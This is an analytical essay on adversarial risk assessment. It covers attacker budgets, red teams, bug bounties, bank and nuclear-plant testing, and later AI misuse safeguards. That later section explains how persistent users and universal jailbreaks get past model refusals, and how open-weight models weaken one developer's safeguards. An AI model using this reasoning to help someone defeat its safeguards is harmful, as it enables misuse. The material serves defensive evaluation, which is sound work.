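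AI tools may be making attackers less averse to work. Allodi and colleagues' model implies that attackers adopt new exploits sooner when those exploits take less effort to develop. The all-powerful attacker of traditional security advice is the special case in which they take no effort. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn published fixes and announcements into exploits. They counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. But Garrity found that the number exploited within 31 days of publication had stayed at about 200, even though the number of flaws published had risen sharply. The rise in Google's count is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't yet show that attackers are no longer averse to work.

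Governments have started to use this evidence. In June, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allowed them to defer the rest. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* lists the four criteria: how exposed the system is, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. These largely match the access, effort and reward that attackers themselves consider. The record of past exploitation is also useful because mass attackers tend to repeat themselves.

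### The cheapest route the attacker knows

An attacker may not know the cheapest route. At the payments firm, where a unit of shock costs the attacker 1 in system 1 and 2 in system 2, the cheapest attack goes through system 1 and costs 5. A saboteur who has only ever worked with system 2 will attack through that system instead, at a cost of 7.5.

Suppose this saboteur could learn to attack system 1 at a one-off cost of 3. A single attack on system 1 would then cost 8, so the saboteur does better to stay with system 2. Two attacks would cost 13 on system 1, including the learning, and 15 on system 2, so learning becomes worthwhile. A perfectly rational saboteur can therefore ignore the cheapest route for a while and then suddenly switch to it.

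A defender who wants to predict the next attack should look at what the attacker knows. But to know how easy an attack could be, the defender needs to find the easiest route that exists, even if attackers don't know about it yet, because they could learn of it without warning. For example, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google's researchers saw one group exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. The software was no weaker after the disclosure, but far more people knew how to attack it.

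### Plausible attackers instead of plausible scenarios

Plausibility is still useful for judging which adversaries exist, what they want and how much they can spend. Adversaries choose their attacks in response to the defence, but a firm's new alarm has little immediate effect on how many extortion gangs there are or how much money they have. The number of gangs and their budgets are therefore more like random events than their choice of attack is.

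Suppose the payments firm makes system 1 harder to disrupt, so that a unit of shock there costs the saboteur 3 instead of 1. An attack through system 1 alone now costs 15, but an attack through system 2 still costs 7.5. The cost to break therefore rises from 5 to 7.5, which stops only attackers with budgets of at least 5 but less than 7.5. Raising the cost at system 1 to 1.5 per unit of shock would have had the same effect.

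To value the measure, the firm needs a probability distribution over budgets. Assume that a failure costs $100 million, that there is a 10% chance each year that a saboteur appears, and that the saboteur attacks whenever the budget allows. The firm might be facing one of two kinds of saboteur:

| Attacker budget | Small-time extortionists | State-backed saboteurs |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 | 70% | 10% |
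| At least 5 but less than 7.5 | 25% | 5% |
| 7.5 or more | 5% | 85% |
| Expected saving per year | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |

If the measure costs $1 million a year, it is worth buying against the extortionists but not against the state, even though the state is more dangerous. The firm would have to make both systems more expensive for the state to attack, or accept the risk.

The National Research Council objected when experts supplied the probabilities of terrorists' decisions directly. This calculation avoids that mistake because the firm estimates the attackers' budgets and then works out which attacks they can afford. But past attacks give only a minimum for those budgets, since attackers who spent 5 may have had plenty left over. Budgets can also grow if a successful gang recruits, and a cheaper tool has much the same effect as a larger budget.

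The attacker's aims matter too. A wealthy saboteur who values success at only 6 won't spend 7.5 on it, and an extortionist may want the firm to survive long enough to pay. Bier points out that some hackers enjoy the challenge of attacking the most secure systems, a motive her model excludes. Extra protection may make a target more attractive to them.

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, make a broader case for ordinary probabilistic analysis in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They argue that American officials focused on worst cases and neglected how unlikely they were. They usually calculate how many attacks there would have to be for a security measure to pay for itself. By their estimate, the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before the attacks of 2001. If the extra spending prevented 45% of losses,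 it would break even only if the country would otherwise face 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, each causing $100 million of damage.

A break-even figure doesn't require guessing which target terrorists will choose. The payments firm can use one too. Its $1 million measure is worthwhile if the annual chance of meeting a saboteur with a budget in the right range is above 1%. The firm may find it easier to judge whether the chance is above 1% than to state it exactly.

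Critics can reply that attacks are rare because the defences work. This is a fair objection to inferring the threat directly from the number of attacks, but deterrence would have to be enormous to account for four attacks a day. Mueller has also collected the cases of people who plotted attacks in the United States after 2001, and many of the plotters were strikingly inept. These cases are useful evidence about attackers' skills, though they probably make the average plotter look worse than he is, since inept plotters are easier to catch.

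Mueller has argued that displacement is a reason to protect fewer targets, because there are so many possible targets that protecting one often just sends terrorists to another. Bier reaches a related conclusion from her model, in which, as the number of sites grows, the defender can cost-effectively reduce the chance of a successful attack only if the number of valuable targets is limited.

### Why the search stays finite

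Analysts can limit their search with a stated attacker budget as well as with plausibility ranking, because they can exclude any scenario that exceeds the budget of every adversary under consideration. This answers the objection that, without plausibility ranking, they would have to consider every far-fetched scenario.

Suppose the payments firm defends against attackers with budgets of up to 6, with the original costs of 1 and 2 per unit of shock. The scenarios that would break the firm within that budget form a small triangle with corners at (5, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 1.5). The analyst can ignore a shock of 50 to system 2, which would break the firm but would cost 100. The analyst can also ignore the design point, which costs 6.6.

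Nuclear regulators already work roughly this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires power plants to defend against a "design basis threat", which describes an attacker rather than a single plot. Its public version includes a determined assault by well-trained people who may have weapons, vehicles and help from an insider. More specific details are secret.

A limit on the attacker's budget depends on the judgement of whoever sets it. Officials who want to justify a large programme can imagine an attacker with an enormous budget, and a company that wants to save money can imagine a weak one. Stating the budget openly at least lets other people challenge it. The analyst also has to know roughly what each action would cost the attacker.

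### Dividing money between accidents and attacks

Most organisations have to protect themselves against accidents and attacks with the same money. Robert Powell analyses this problem in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007), including the case of threats with both a strategic and a non-strategic part, such as bioterrorism and natural outbreaks of new diseases. A hospital laboratory that can identify a dangerous infection is useful against both, so the defender should count both benefits.

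The payments firm can do the same. If its earlier failure probabilities are annual and it can reduce its exposure to one of the two systems by 1, system 2 is the better choice for accidents alone, by about 0.02 percentage points. But only reducing its exposure to system 1 raises the cost to break, from 5 to 7.5.

If a failure is equally bad whatever its cause, system 1 becomes the better choice once the annual chance of an attack by someone with a budget between 5 and 7.5 exceeds about 1 in 5,000. The firm can see that the chance is probably higher than that without knowing it precisely. After this first reduction, both routes cost the saboteur 7.5, so strengthening only one of them would not prevent any more attacks. If the firm can afford only one more reduction, it should choose system 2, because that prevents more accidents.

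In other cases the defender needs separate protections, such as a flood wall and a security guard. Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier studied how to balance the two kinds in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (2007). In their model, the attacker decides whether to attack and how much effort to make. Protection doesn't change the force of a natural disaster, but it may lead the attacker to try harder to make up for the lower chance of success, or to try less because the attack has become less rewarding.

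A simple contest with invented numbers shows both effects. The attacker's chance of success is e/(e + d), where e is the attacker's effort and d is the protection. The attacker gains 16 from success and loses 1 for each unit of effort. The effort that maximizes the attacker's expected net gain is √(16d) − d, as long as d is below 16. The last column shows a storm whose chance of causing damage follows the same formula, but with its strength, e, fixed at 3.

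| Protection | Attacker's best effort | Chance that the attack succeeds | Chance that the storm causes damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 43% |
| 9 | 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 16 | 0 | 0% | 16% |

Raising protection from 1 to 4 does more against the storm, because the attacker responds by trying harder. Raising it from 4 to 9 does more against the attacker, who begins to lose interest, and at 16 the attacker gives up. If the two threats are equally likely and equally damaging, a defender with little money should therefore spend more on the storm. A defender with a larger budget can justify spending enough on the guard to discourage the attacker.

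## Red teams as reverse stress tests run by an adversary

A defender deciding how much to spend on a guard needs some idea of how hard it would be to get past. The saboteur's costs were given in the payments firm example, but a real firm has to find them out, and the most direct way is to pay somebody to attack it. A *red team* is a group of people, or an automated system, that a defender commissions to cause a defined failure by acting as an adversary would.

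### Working backward from the failure

The exercise follows the steps of a reverse stress test, with an attacker's resources in place of the reference distribution:

1. The firm defines the failure, which here is a loss of 15.
2. It sets the attacker's budget, knowledge and access. The team might have 8 to spend, know what a recently dismissed technician would know, and start without a working password.
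3. The team works backward from the loss. It asks which system would have to go wrong, who is able to change that system and how to get hold of that person's access, until it arrives at something it can do on the first day.
4. The team carries out the plan, stopping short of real damage, and records each step and its cost.

A red team looks for a breaking scenario that is easy enough to carry out and worth the trouble, rather than the most probable one. It reports that a team with a given level of access reached the point of failure and what resources that took, but it doesn't estimate a probability.

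The team also works on the real firm instead of a model of it. People who walk around the premises looking for a way in might well notice a forgotten site, like the third one in the guard's game. An attacker-defender model could not reveal such a site.

### Audits, penetration tests and scripted exercises

Several other exercises look similar but leave the tester less choice.

| Exercise | Fixed at the start | What the tester looks for |
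|---|---|---|
| Forward stress test | A scenario | The loss it would cause |
| Audit | A list of required protections | Protections that are missing or faulty |
| Penetration test with a fixed scope | A list of systems | Flaws in those systems |
| Red team | A failure and an attacker's resources | Any route to the failure |

Suppose an intruder could phone the payments firm's helpdesk, pretend to be an engineer and get a new password. An auditor might confirm that the firm has a written rule about checking callers' identities. Testers hired to probe the payment server would never phone the helpdesk, but a red team probably would, because a call takes little effort.

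An exercise can include an enemy and still be a forward stress test if the attackers follow a script, because they cannot switch to a better plan when they notice one. The National Research Council pointed out that TOPOFF 3, a very large American terrorism exercise, rehearsed the response to attacks that the organisers had scripted in advance.

Asking whether the testers may choose their own route is a better way to tell these exercises apart than going by their labels. British regulators, for instance, use "penetration testing" to describe a red-team exercise.

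### What success and failure show

Suppose the payments firm's red team knows system 2 well and breaks the firm through it at a cost of 7.5. This shows that the cost to break the firm is at most 7.5. The actual cost is 5, through system 1, but the team missed that route. If the firm repairs only system 2, an attacker can still break the firm through system 1 at a cost of 5.

A red team's findings are a poor guide to how a firm should divide its money. In its bioterrorism review, the National Research Council warned that red teaming "only reveals vulnerabilities" and does not directly support choices among kinds of defence. The Council still recommended it as a fairly inexpensive way for officials to learn what they had overlooked, and as a check on the scenarios emphasised in a risk assessment.

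The upper limit also depends on the advantages the firm gave the team. The cost to break includes exposure, but a team with the firm's permission does not risk prison. If the firm also gave the team a password, the exercise shows what an insider could do, and an outsider's cost to break would include obtaining one.

When a red team fails, the firm learns only that this team, with this budget, found nothing. Engineers can conclude more from equipment tests. If a valve fails with probability p each time it operates, independently of the other times, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the valve fails less than 1% of the time.

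Now suppose a red team sends 300 forged requests to a bank's login page, which rejects them all. If the team drew the requests at random from all possible forgeries, the rule applies, and the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of forgeries work. But suppose there are 10,000 possible forgeries and one of them works. The team had a 97% chance of missing it, while an attacker who can send all 10,000 is certain to find it and can then use it every time. The 1% limit is correct for the share of forgeries that work, but the bank wanted to know how often an attacker would get in.

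Real teams try their best ideas first, so 300 failed attempts are more reassuring than 300 failures chosen at random would be. But many of the attempts will be variations on the same idea, so they are far from independent, and later attackers may have different ideas, more time or better tools. The same applies when an AI developer's testers have failed 300 times to get past a model's safeguards.

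A red team's failure to find a route is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the team was to succeed if a route existed. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 50% chance that a route exists within the team's budget. The team's failure lowers that chance to about 17% if it would find such a route four times out of five, but only to about 44% if it would find one just one time in five. The firm can roughly estimate the team's ability by leaving a few known weaknesses in place and counting how many the team finds, although weaknesses that nobody knows about may be harder to find.

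### Paying strangers for a break

A firm can reduce its dependence on a single team by letting anyone try to break its product. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed using rewards to measure how secure a product is. He reasoned that "omnipotent adversaries don't break into systems, people do", so he defined the cost to break as the lowest expected cost, for anyone, of discovering and exploiting a vulnerability.

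If a tester sells a working method of breaking into a product for $5,000, the cost to break is at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the method for the same price. To find a lower limit, the product's maker offers a reward for every new vulnerability, repairs each one and continues until the reports stop. Schechter argues that if nobody will supply another for $20,000, the cost to break is at least $20,000. The maker can avoid overpaying for easy discoveries by starting with a small reward and raising it over time, because a tester who waits for a higher reward risks another tester reporting the vulnerability first.

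Schechter hoped firms would buy vulnerabilities in their competitors' products as well as their own, with a trusted third party to verify the purchase and keep the details secret. A firm could then prove that its product was harder to break, and customers would have a reason to pay for security.

The upper limit is more reliable than the lower one, which assumes that capable people hear about the reward and think the search is worth the effort. Suppose a vulnerability costs $10,000 to find, and two testers are equally likely to find it first. With a reward of $15,000, each can expect to receive only $7,500, so both may stay away. An observer who sees no reports would then wrongly conclude that the vulnerability costs more than $15,000 to find. Someone who can sell it to a criminal or a government for more than the reward may not report it either.

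Even an accurate figure can be misread. Schechter notes that a $1,000 cost to break protects $100 from a thief only if the thief cannot spread that cost over ten or more thefts. The reward is also the price of one flaw in one product, while an attack on a bank might need several flaws and a convincing phone call. A price is still more informative than a report that testers found the system "secure". In *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems*, Lie and Satyanarayanan likewise regard penetration tests as too ad hoc to measure a system's strength against a determined attacker, and propose public challenges as part of the remedy.

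### Testing banks against likely attackers

British regulators have run red-team tests of financial firms since 2014 under the CBEST scheme. Each test begins with the failure, according to the Bank of England's guide for participating firms, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The regulator names the services whose disruption could harm customers or the financial system, and the firm identifies the computer systems behind them. The regulator and the firm agree on what the testers should try to achieve, such as making a service unavailable or altering its data.

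One outside company then studies who might attack the firm and writes scenarios. A second company carries them out on the firm's live systems, and only a small group of the firm's staff knows about the test. The project usually takes 9 to 12 months, including about 14 weeks of testing.

The first company brings plausibility back when it writes the scenarios. It profiles the attackers who could reasonably be expected to target the firm and builds scenarios around the highest-scoring ones, "focusing on what is probable rather than theoretically possible". This is a reasonable way to choose the attackers, but the scenarios also describe their methods and draw on real past attacks, so the tests lean towards routes that somebody has already used. Such tests work well for simulating criminals who repeat themselves, but less well for simulating a patient group that is studying one particular bank.

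The guide lets testers pursue unplanned targets they come across, and change a scenario after discussing it with the firm and, where necessary, the regulator. If they notice a promising route outside the scope, the regulators encourage the firm to test it later.

Other rules make the testers weaker than the attackers they imitate. They have to obey the law, and they have only weeks, while a real attacker may have months to prepare. The rules may also forbid physical break-ins and attacks that flood a system with traffic. If progress is slow, the firm can give the testers a "leg up", for instance by letting them continue from inside the network. At the end, the testers give their opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and resources. This helps keep the firm from mistaking a shortage of time for security, but it is weaker evidence than an attack the testers actually carried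 out.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) summarises 13 of these assessments. Testers exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords, staff who kept passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that did little or nothing to check who was calling. The regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. The count leaves out failed attempts and what the tactics cost, so it cannot show how much an attacker would have to spend to breach a typical bank. Still, the testers were often imitating foreign states and organised criminals, but they got a long way by using ordinary weaknesses.

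The regulators also strongly encourage firms to hire a different company for each test. In the earlier example, there was still a 17% chance that a route existed after a capable team failed to find one. If a second, equally capable team also fails, the chance drops to about 4% when its blind spots are unrelated to the first team's, but stays at 17% when it would overlook exactly the same routes. Testers who trained alongside the people who designed the defences can share the designers' blind spots, because they may take for granted what an attacker would question.

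The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires significant financial institutions to undergo such a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The ECB has adopted the TIBER-EU framework for the banks it supervises, and in *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) it announced the version that matches the new law. In its guide for those banks, the ECB (2025) says the testers imitate real attackers who, on the available intelligence, are "perceived as posing a genuine threat". European banks therefore have to face an intruder who has studied their defences, but in a separate exercise from the ECB's 2026 reverse stress test, which didn't require this.

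### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) leaves less to each site's judgement, because its design basis threat already describes the attackers. The NRC stages mock assaults on power plants on a three-year cycle to test whether they can stop those attackers. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* explains how these exercises worked in 2025.

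The failure is serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. Working backward from it leads to "target sets", the smallest combinations of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause that damage. Destroying a complete target set is a breaking scenario. Inspectors walk around the site, learn where the guards will be and try out attacks on a model of the plant. They then design assaults on potential weak points with help from serving members of US special forces. A mock force carries out these assaults with simulated weapons against one group of guards, while the plant's normal guard force stays on duty in case of a real attack.

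In 2025, the Commission ran 33 exercises, nearly all of them at power plants. It rated the defence effective in 30 and ineffective in two. In the other exercise, the attackers simulated the loss of only part of a target set.

These results do not mean that a plant has a 91% chance of repelling an attack. The Commission chooses the sites by rotation, but real attackers would choose their own, and would go to the weaker plants if they could recognise them. The exercises also cover only attackers within the design basis threat. In the essay *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026), a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, points out that the Commission never required plants to defend themselves against attacks by jets or drones. He recounts that al Qaeda considered flying an airliner into a nuclear plant near New York in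 2001, but decided against it partly because it wrongly believed that the airspace had special protection.

Lyman's history of the programme shows how strongly people can object to being tested. By 1998, an earlier series of mock assaults had covered 57 plants, and 27 had failed to stop the attackers, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. Under pressure from the industry, the Commission ended the programme that summer, but it had to bring the tests back after staff members objected and told the press. Lyman says plants have improved a great deal since then, although about 5–10% still fail each year.

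After the cycle that ends in 2028, the Commission plans to stop running the assaults itself and instead observe a single exercise at each plant, run by the owner. It presents the wider set of changes as a way to improve efficiency and reduce unnecessary burdens, and it wants owners to find their own deficiencies. Lyman, a long-standing critic of the industry, objects that owners will have many opportunities to tilt the exercise in their own favour. Even without cheating, owners who design both the defence and the attack may leave out a route they have never thought of. A run of successful exercises would then be weaker evidence than it is today.

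### The exercise that seemed too unrealistic

Planners can also remove a scenario before anyone has worked out what an attacker would need to carry it out. The 9/11 Commission found that one idea for an exercise at NORAD, the military command that defends North American airspace, had a hijacked airliner arriving from overseas and crashing into the Pentagon. Planners put it aside early on, partly because it would distract from the main subject, a war in Korea, and partly "as too unrealistic". *Pentagon crash 'too unrealistic'* (Bender, 2004), a Boston Globe report, dates the request to April 2001, five months before the attacks. A spokesman for the Joint Chiefs of Staff confirmed to the press that they had rejected the scenario as impractical.

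This case is limited evidence, because the planned exercise was a scripted test of the military's readiness in which nobody would have been searching for the terrorists' best route. The imagined aircraft came from abroad, and planners assumed they would have time to identify it and send up fighters. The real hijackers took over domestic flights, so the exercise might have left the most dangerous assumption untested.

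Running an exercise doesn't guarantee a solution either. In 1998, the White House official Richard Clarke led a paper exercise in which terrorists filled a small jet with explosives in Atlanta and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send fighters, but they would have to ask the president for rules of engagement and had no procedure for asking. The exercise ended without a clear answer.

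The Commission also reports that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center never worked through, from the terrorists' point of view, how to use an aircraft as a weapon. The Commission believed that doing so would soon have revealed that the hardest requirement was finding someone willing to die and able to fly a large jet. This would have given the authorities something specific to look for, which even an accurate probability for the whole scenario would not have done.

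Judgements about an attacker's aims can be wrong too. In 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration considered the possibility of a suicide hijacking. They thought it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to negotiate the release of prisoners, which the analysts took to be the main goal. That reasoning would have been sensible for many earlier hijackers, but al Qaeda had a different goal.

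### How much freedom to give the team

The planners who rejected the airliner scenario faced more possible threats than any government can rehearse. Clarke told the Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many, at a time when warnings of terrorist threats numbered at least in the tens of thousands. A red team without limits can also waste a lot of effort on routes that no real attacker would use.

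Suppose the payments firm gives its team a budget of 40, and the team carries out an ingenious attack that costs 30. If no attacker the firm expects to face can spend more than 8, fixing that weakness will prevent no attacks, and the route that costs 5 will still be open. The firm would have done better to give the team a budget of 8 and ask for the cheapest route it could find.

This is a good reason to limit the team's resources, but a weaker one for letting the defender's staff rule out routes that seem far-fetched. The staff may have left a route unguarded because it seemed far-fetched. A firm could instead require anyone who rules out a route to estimate what using it would cost and which attackers could afford it. Other people could then check the estimate, whereas they can't check a bare claim that the route is unrealistic.

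The National Research Council thought that a red team should be immersed in the enemy's culture, tactics and beliefs. Such immersion should keep the team away from routes that would never occur to a real attacker. But a team that imitates known attackers very closely is less likely to discover what a new attacker might do.

The European framework is meant to allow for both. *What's new for TIBER-EU?* (2025), by the security company NVISO, explains that testers carry out three scenarios, at most one of which may depart from the threat intelligence. In this "scenario-X", they can explore future attack methods or others that seem relevant. If the plan doesn't include one, the testers can convert another scenario during the test with the agreement of everyone involved. But scenario-X is optional, so a bank can complete the test without anyone trying a route outside the threat intelligence.

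## Which AI misuse scenarios to guard against

European banks can build most of their test scenarios from what known attackers have already done. AI developers have fewer past attacks to draw on, and they face a wider range of possible harms because anyone with an account can ask a model for almost anything. They rely on *safeguards*, measures that keep users from getting harmful help, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers and banning accounts. They have to decide what these safeguards should block and which attacks to test them against.

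*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), sorts the risks partly by who intends harm. In a *mistake*, nobody intends harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might burn out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. In *misuse*, a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. Misuse needs a different approach because the user is an adversary.

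Real traffic is a fair guide to which mistakes a developer should fix first. If a model sometimes gives wrong doses for medicines, the developer can multiply each error rate by the number of people who ask and the harm a wrong dose would do, then fix the worst errors first. This works because nobody is searching for the questions that the model gets wrong. It is less reliable when people keep asking until they hear what they hoped for, such as permission to stop taking a medicine, because they are selecting the model's errors even though they mean no harm.

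### A low failure rate and a persistent user

Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, 100 of them for seriously dangerous help, and the safeguards fail on 10 of those. The developer can truthfully report that only 0.001% of the model's answers give dangerous help. But the figure is low mainly because dangerous requests are rare. With ten times as much ordinary traffic, it would drop to 0.0001%, even though the model would still give dangerous help in response to the same 10 requests.

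The 10% failure rate among dangerous requests is more informative, but it doesn't measure what happens when a user rewords a refused request and tries again.

| Why 10% of dangerous requests succeed | Chance of an answer in one attempt | Chance within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 10% chance | 10% | 88% |
| One wording in ten works for every question | 10% | 100%, if the user tries ten different wordings |
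| The model always answers one question in ten and never answers the others | 10% | 10% |

A *jailbreak* is any trick that gets a model to answer what it should refuse. Security researchers call a jailbreak universal if the same wording works for every question, and a user who finds one can reuse it for the rest of a project. The developer cannot tell these cases apart by sampling ordinary conversations, because ordinary users seldom try 20 versions of a dangerous question. It has to test the model as a persistent user would. Each attempt also puts such a user at risk of a ban, so the number of attempts is only part of the difficulty they face.

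### What "plausible" and "reasonably foreseeable" let in

Developers usually choose misuse scenarios by threat modelling, in which experts describe who might attack, how they would use the model and how much harm would follow. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind want it to produce realistic descriptions of "the most plausible pathways to harm". The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, reports that Anthropic maps "plausible" catastrophic scenarios by actor, attack pathway and harm. Both companies also set *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which a model could seriously help such an attack and would need stronger safeguards.

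"Plausible" could mean that some real group could have the motive and means to carry out the attack. This standard excludes fantasies but keeps attacks that are cheap and unfamiliar. The "most plausible" pathway could also mean the one experts think most likely, in which case the developer is ranking attacks by probability before considering how attackers will respond to the safeguards. Shah and colleagues' paper supports both readings, since they want to anticipate risks "even before they start to appear likely" but leave the more speculative ones to future research.

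Thresholds make a poor choice of scenario less harmful. A developer whose model crosses a threshold for biology can restrict help with dangerous biology in general, whatever plot the experts had in mind when they set the threshold. But the choice matters again when the developer tests the safeguards, because someone has to write the harmful requests, and they won't write any for a pathway that nobody thought plausible.

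A developer can also define the attacker instead of the attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes a novice with less than $30,000 and estimates how much time such people would be willing to spend. A template from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes the attacker's costs in the risk threshold. In its example, the risk is unacceptable if a model can autonomously carry out the kind of cyberattacks associated with states, for no more than the cost of employing people to do it.

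The European Union's AI Act uses a different phrase, defining systemic risk partly by a model's "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Providers of the most advanced models can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which its drafters expected to apply to about 5–15 companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Documents*, providers that sign the code commit to identifying systemic risks and developing scenarios for each one. They then gather outside information, test the AI model, and model and estimate the risk. The risk modelling must use "at least state-of-the-art methods", a requirement quoted by the Future of Life Institute.

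"Foreseeable" suits deliberate misuse better than "most plausible" does, because an event can be foreseeable and still be improbable. Users who reword a refused request or copy a published jailbreak are foreseeable, however rare they are. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code also applies the term to the software that people may connect to a model and the computing power they may give it. A provider that can foresee users attaching tools therefore shouldn't test only the bare model. Where data are too poor for a complete assessment, the chapter invokes the precautionary principle and tells providers to extrapolate from current trends, so the absence of past attacks is not enough to exclude a scenario.

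The phrase excludes methods that no careful provider could have anticipated, but it is less clear how hard a provider has to look. A company that hardly searches will foresee very little, and only the word "reasonably" and the demand for state-of-the-art methods prevent it from using that as an excuse. The code is more specific about security. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that providers have to name the attackers their security measures should stop.

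### A model of cyber misuse, step by step

The kind of risk modelling the code asks for is still new. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried it on nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, they calculate:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

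Suppose, for example, that 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $100 million. If AI lets each gang make 30 attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, it becomes $240 million. Murray and colleagues estimate such changes in six steps:

1. They combine types of attacker, target and method, and select nine scenarios.
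2. They break each scenario into the four quantities above, and the chance of success into the stages of an attack. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do.
3. They estimate each quantity for attackers who get no useful help from AI, using past incidents and expert review.
4. They choose tests that indicate how capable an AI model is. One is Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and the other is BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities.
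5. They ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could complete the tests up to a given level of difficulty.
6. They repeatedly draw values from the experts' ranges and multiply them, which gives a distribution of annual damage instead of a single figure.

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated risk was higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the others, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. The model also assessed the ransomware scenario, and there the humans expected a much larger increase in risk than it did, possibly more than ten times as large.

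The attacker's choices affect several parts of the model. The numbers of attackers and attempts result from such choices, and experts have to estimate them directly, as they did for the 2006 US bioterrorism assessment. The experts estimate these numbers separately for each level of AI capability, but not for each defence the victims might adopt.

Intruders also have a choice at stages where they can use only one of several techniques. Suppose technique A works 10% of the time and technique B 30%, but attackers have used A in 80% of past attempts and B in the rest. Weighting by past use gives a 14% chance of success. A defender who relies on that figure and can cut either A's success rate to 2% or B's to 5% would protect A, because that lowers the overall chance to 7.6% instead of 9%. But attackers who know the success rates will use whichever technique works better, so protecting A leaves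 their chance at 30%, while protecting B lowers it to 10% because they would switch to A.

The estimates also fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts' explanation was that current AI tools would hinder or mislead these attackers. But an attacker who finds a tool unhelpful can stop using it, so access to AI should lower the risk only if attackers misjudge the tool. Murray and colleagues suggest that the estimates also fell partly because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, leaving out high values that had raised the average.

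Plausibility had already shaped the results by then, because the team favoured scenarios that had been common in the past and removed those it considered unrealistic. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. It starts from as many as 560 combinations in the cyber example. They add a rule to also look for scenarios that were impossible before AI, which partly corrects for the bias towards familiar attacks.

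The nine models are separate, so they cannot show a gang giving up ransomware for fraud when ransomware becomes harder. They also leave out new defences and assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues made this assumption because determined attackers could still get past the safeguards of leading AI models. They suggest later versions could multiply the risk by the chance that an attacker gets access. That chance doesn't depend only on one developer's safeguards, because a user refused by one AI model can try another.

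### When another model will do

Suppose two companies' models can both give the help that a harmful project needs. Getting past the first model's safeguards takes 20 days of work, and getting past the second's takes 5. If the first company improves its safeguards so that they take 60 days to defeat, an attacker still needs only 5 days to get the help, by using the second model.

An attacker may also be able to use an *open-weight* model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download, run privately and modify. The developer cannot ban its users or withdraw copies they have already downloaded. If such a model is good enough for the attacker's project, safeguards on every other model may barely hinder the attacker.

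This suggests that a single developer's safeguards probably achieve little when many models can give the same help, such as writing a convincing phishing email. They may achieve more when only the most advanced models can help. If the first company's model is the only one capable of helping, raising the effort required from 20 days to 60 stops everyone who would have spent between 20 and 60 days, until a less guarded model can give the same help.

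How long safeguards delay misuse depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. In late 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the lag was about three months on average, and the UK AI Security Institute put it at about four to eight months. These estimates concern broad capability, so the lag could be longer or shorter for a particular kind of misuse. Defenders can use even a few months to repair vulnerable software, perhaps with the same AI model that attackers want. If nobody uses the time, the safeguards only postpone the harm. The delay starts again with each more capable generation of models, so well-guarded developers could keep withholding the newest abilities even as older ones spread.

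Attackers don't always switch as readily as this argument assumes, since many prefer the tools they already know. Developers can also take the argument too far. If two models' safeguards each take 5 days to get past, either company can say that improving its own would be pointless while the other's stay weak. Both would be right, but if both improved, an attacker would need more than 5 days. One solution is a code that applies to all the leading companies at once.

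### How OpenAI attacked its own model

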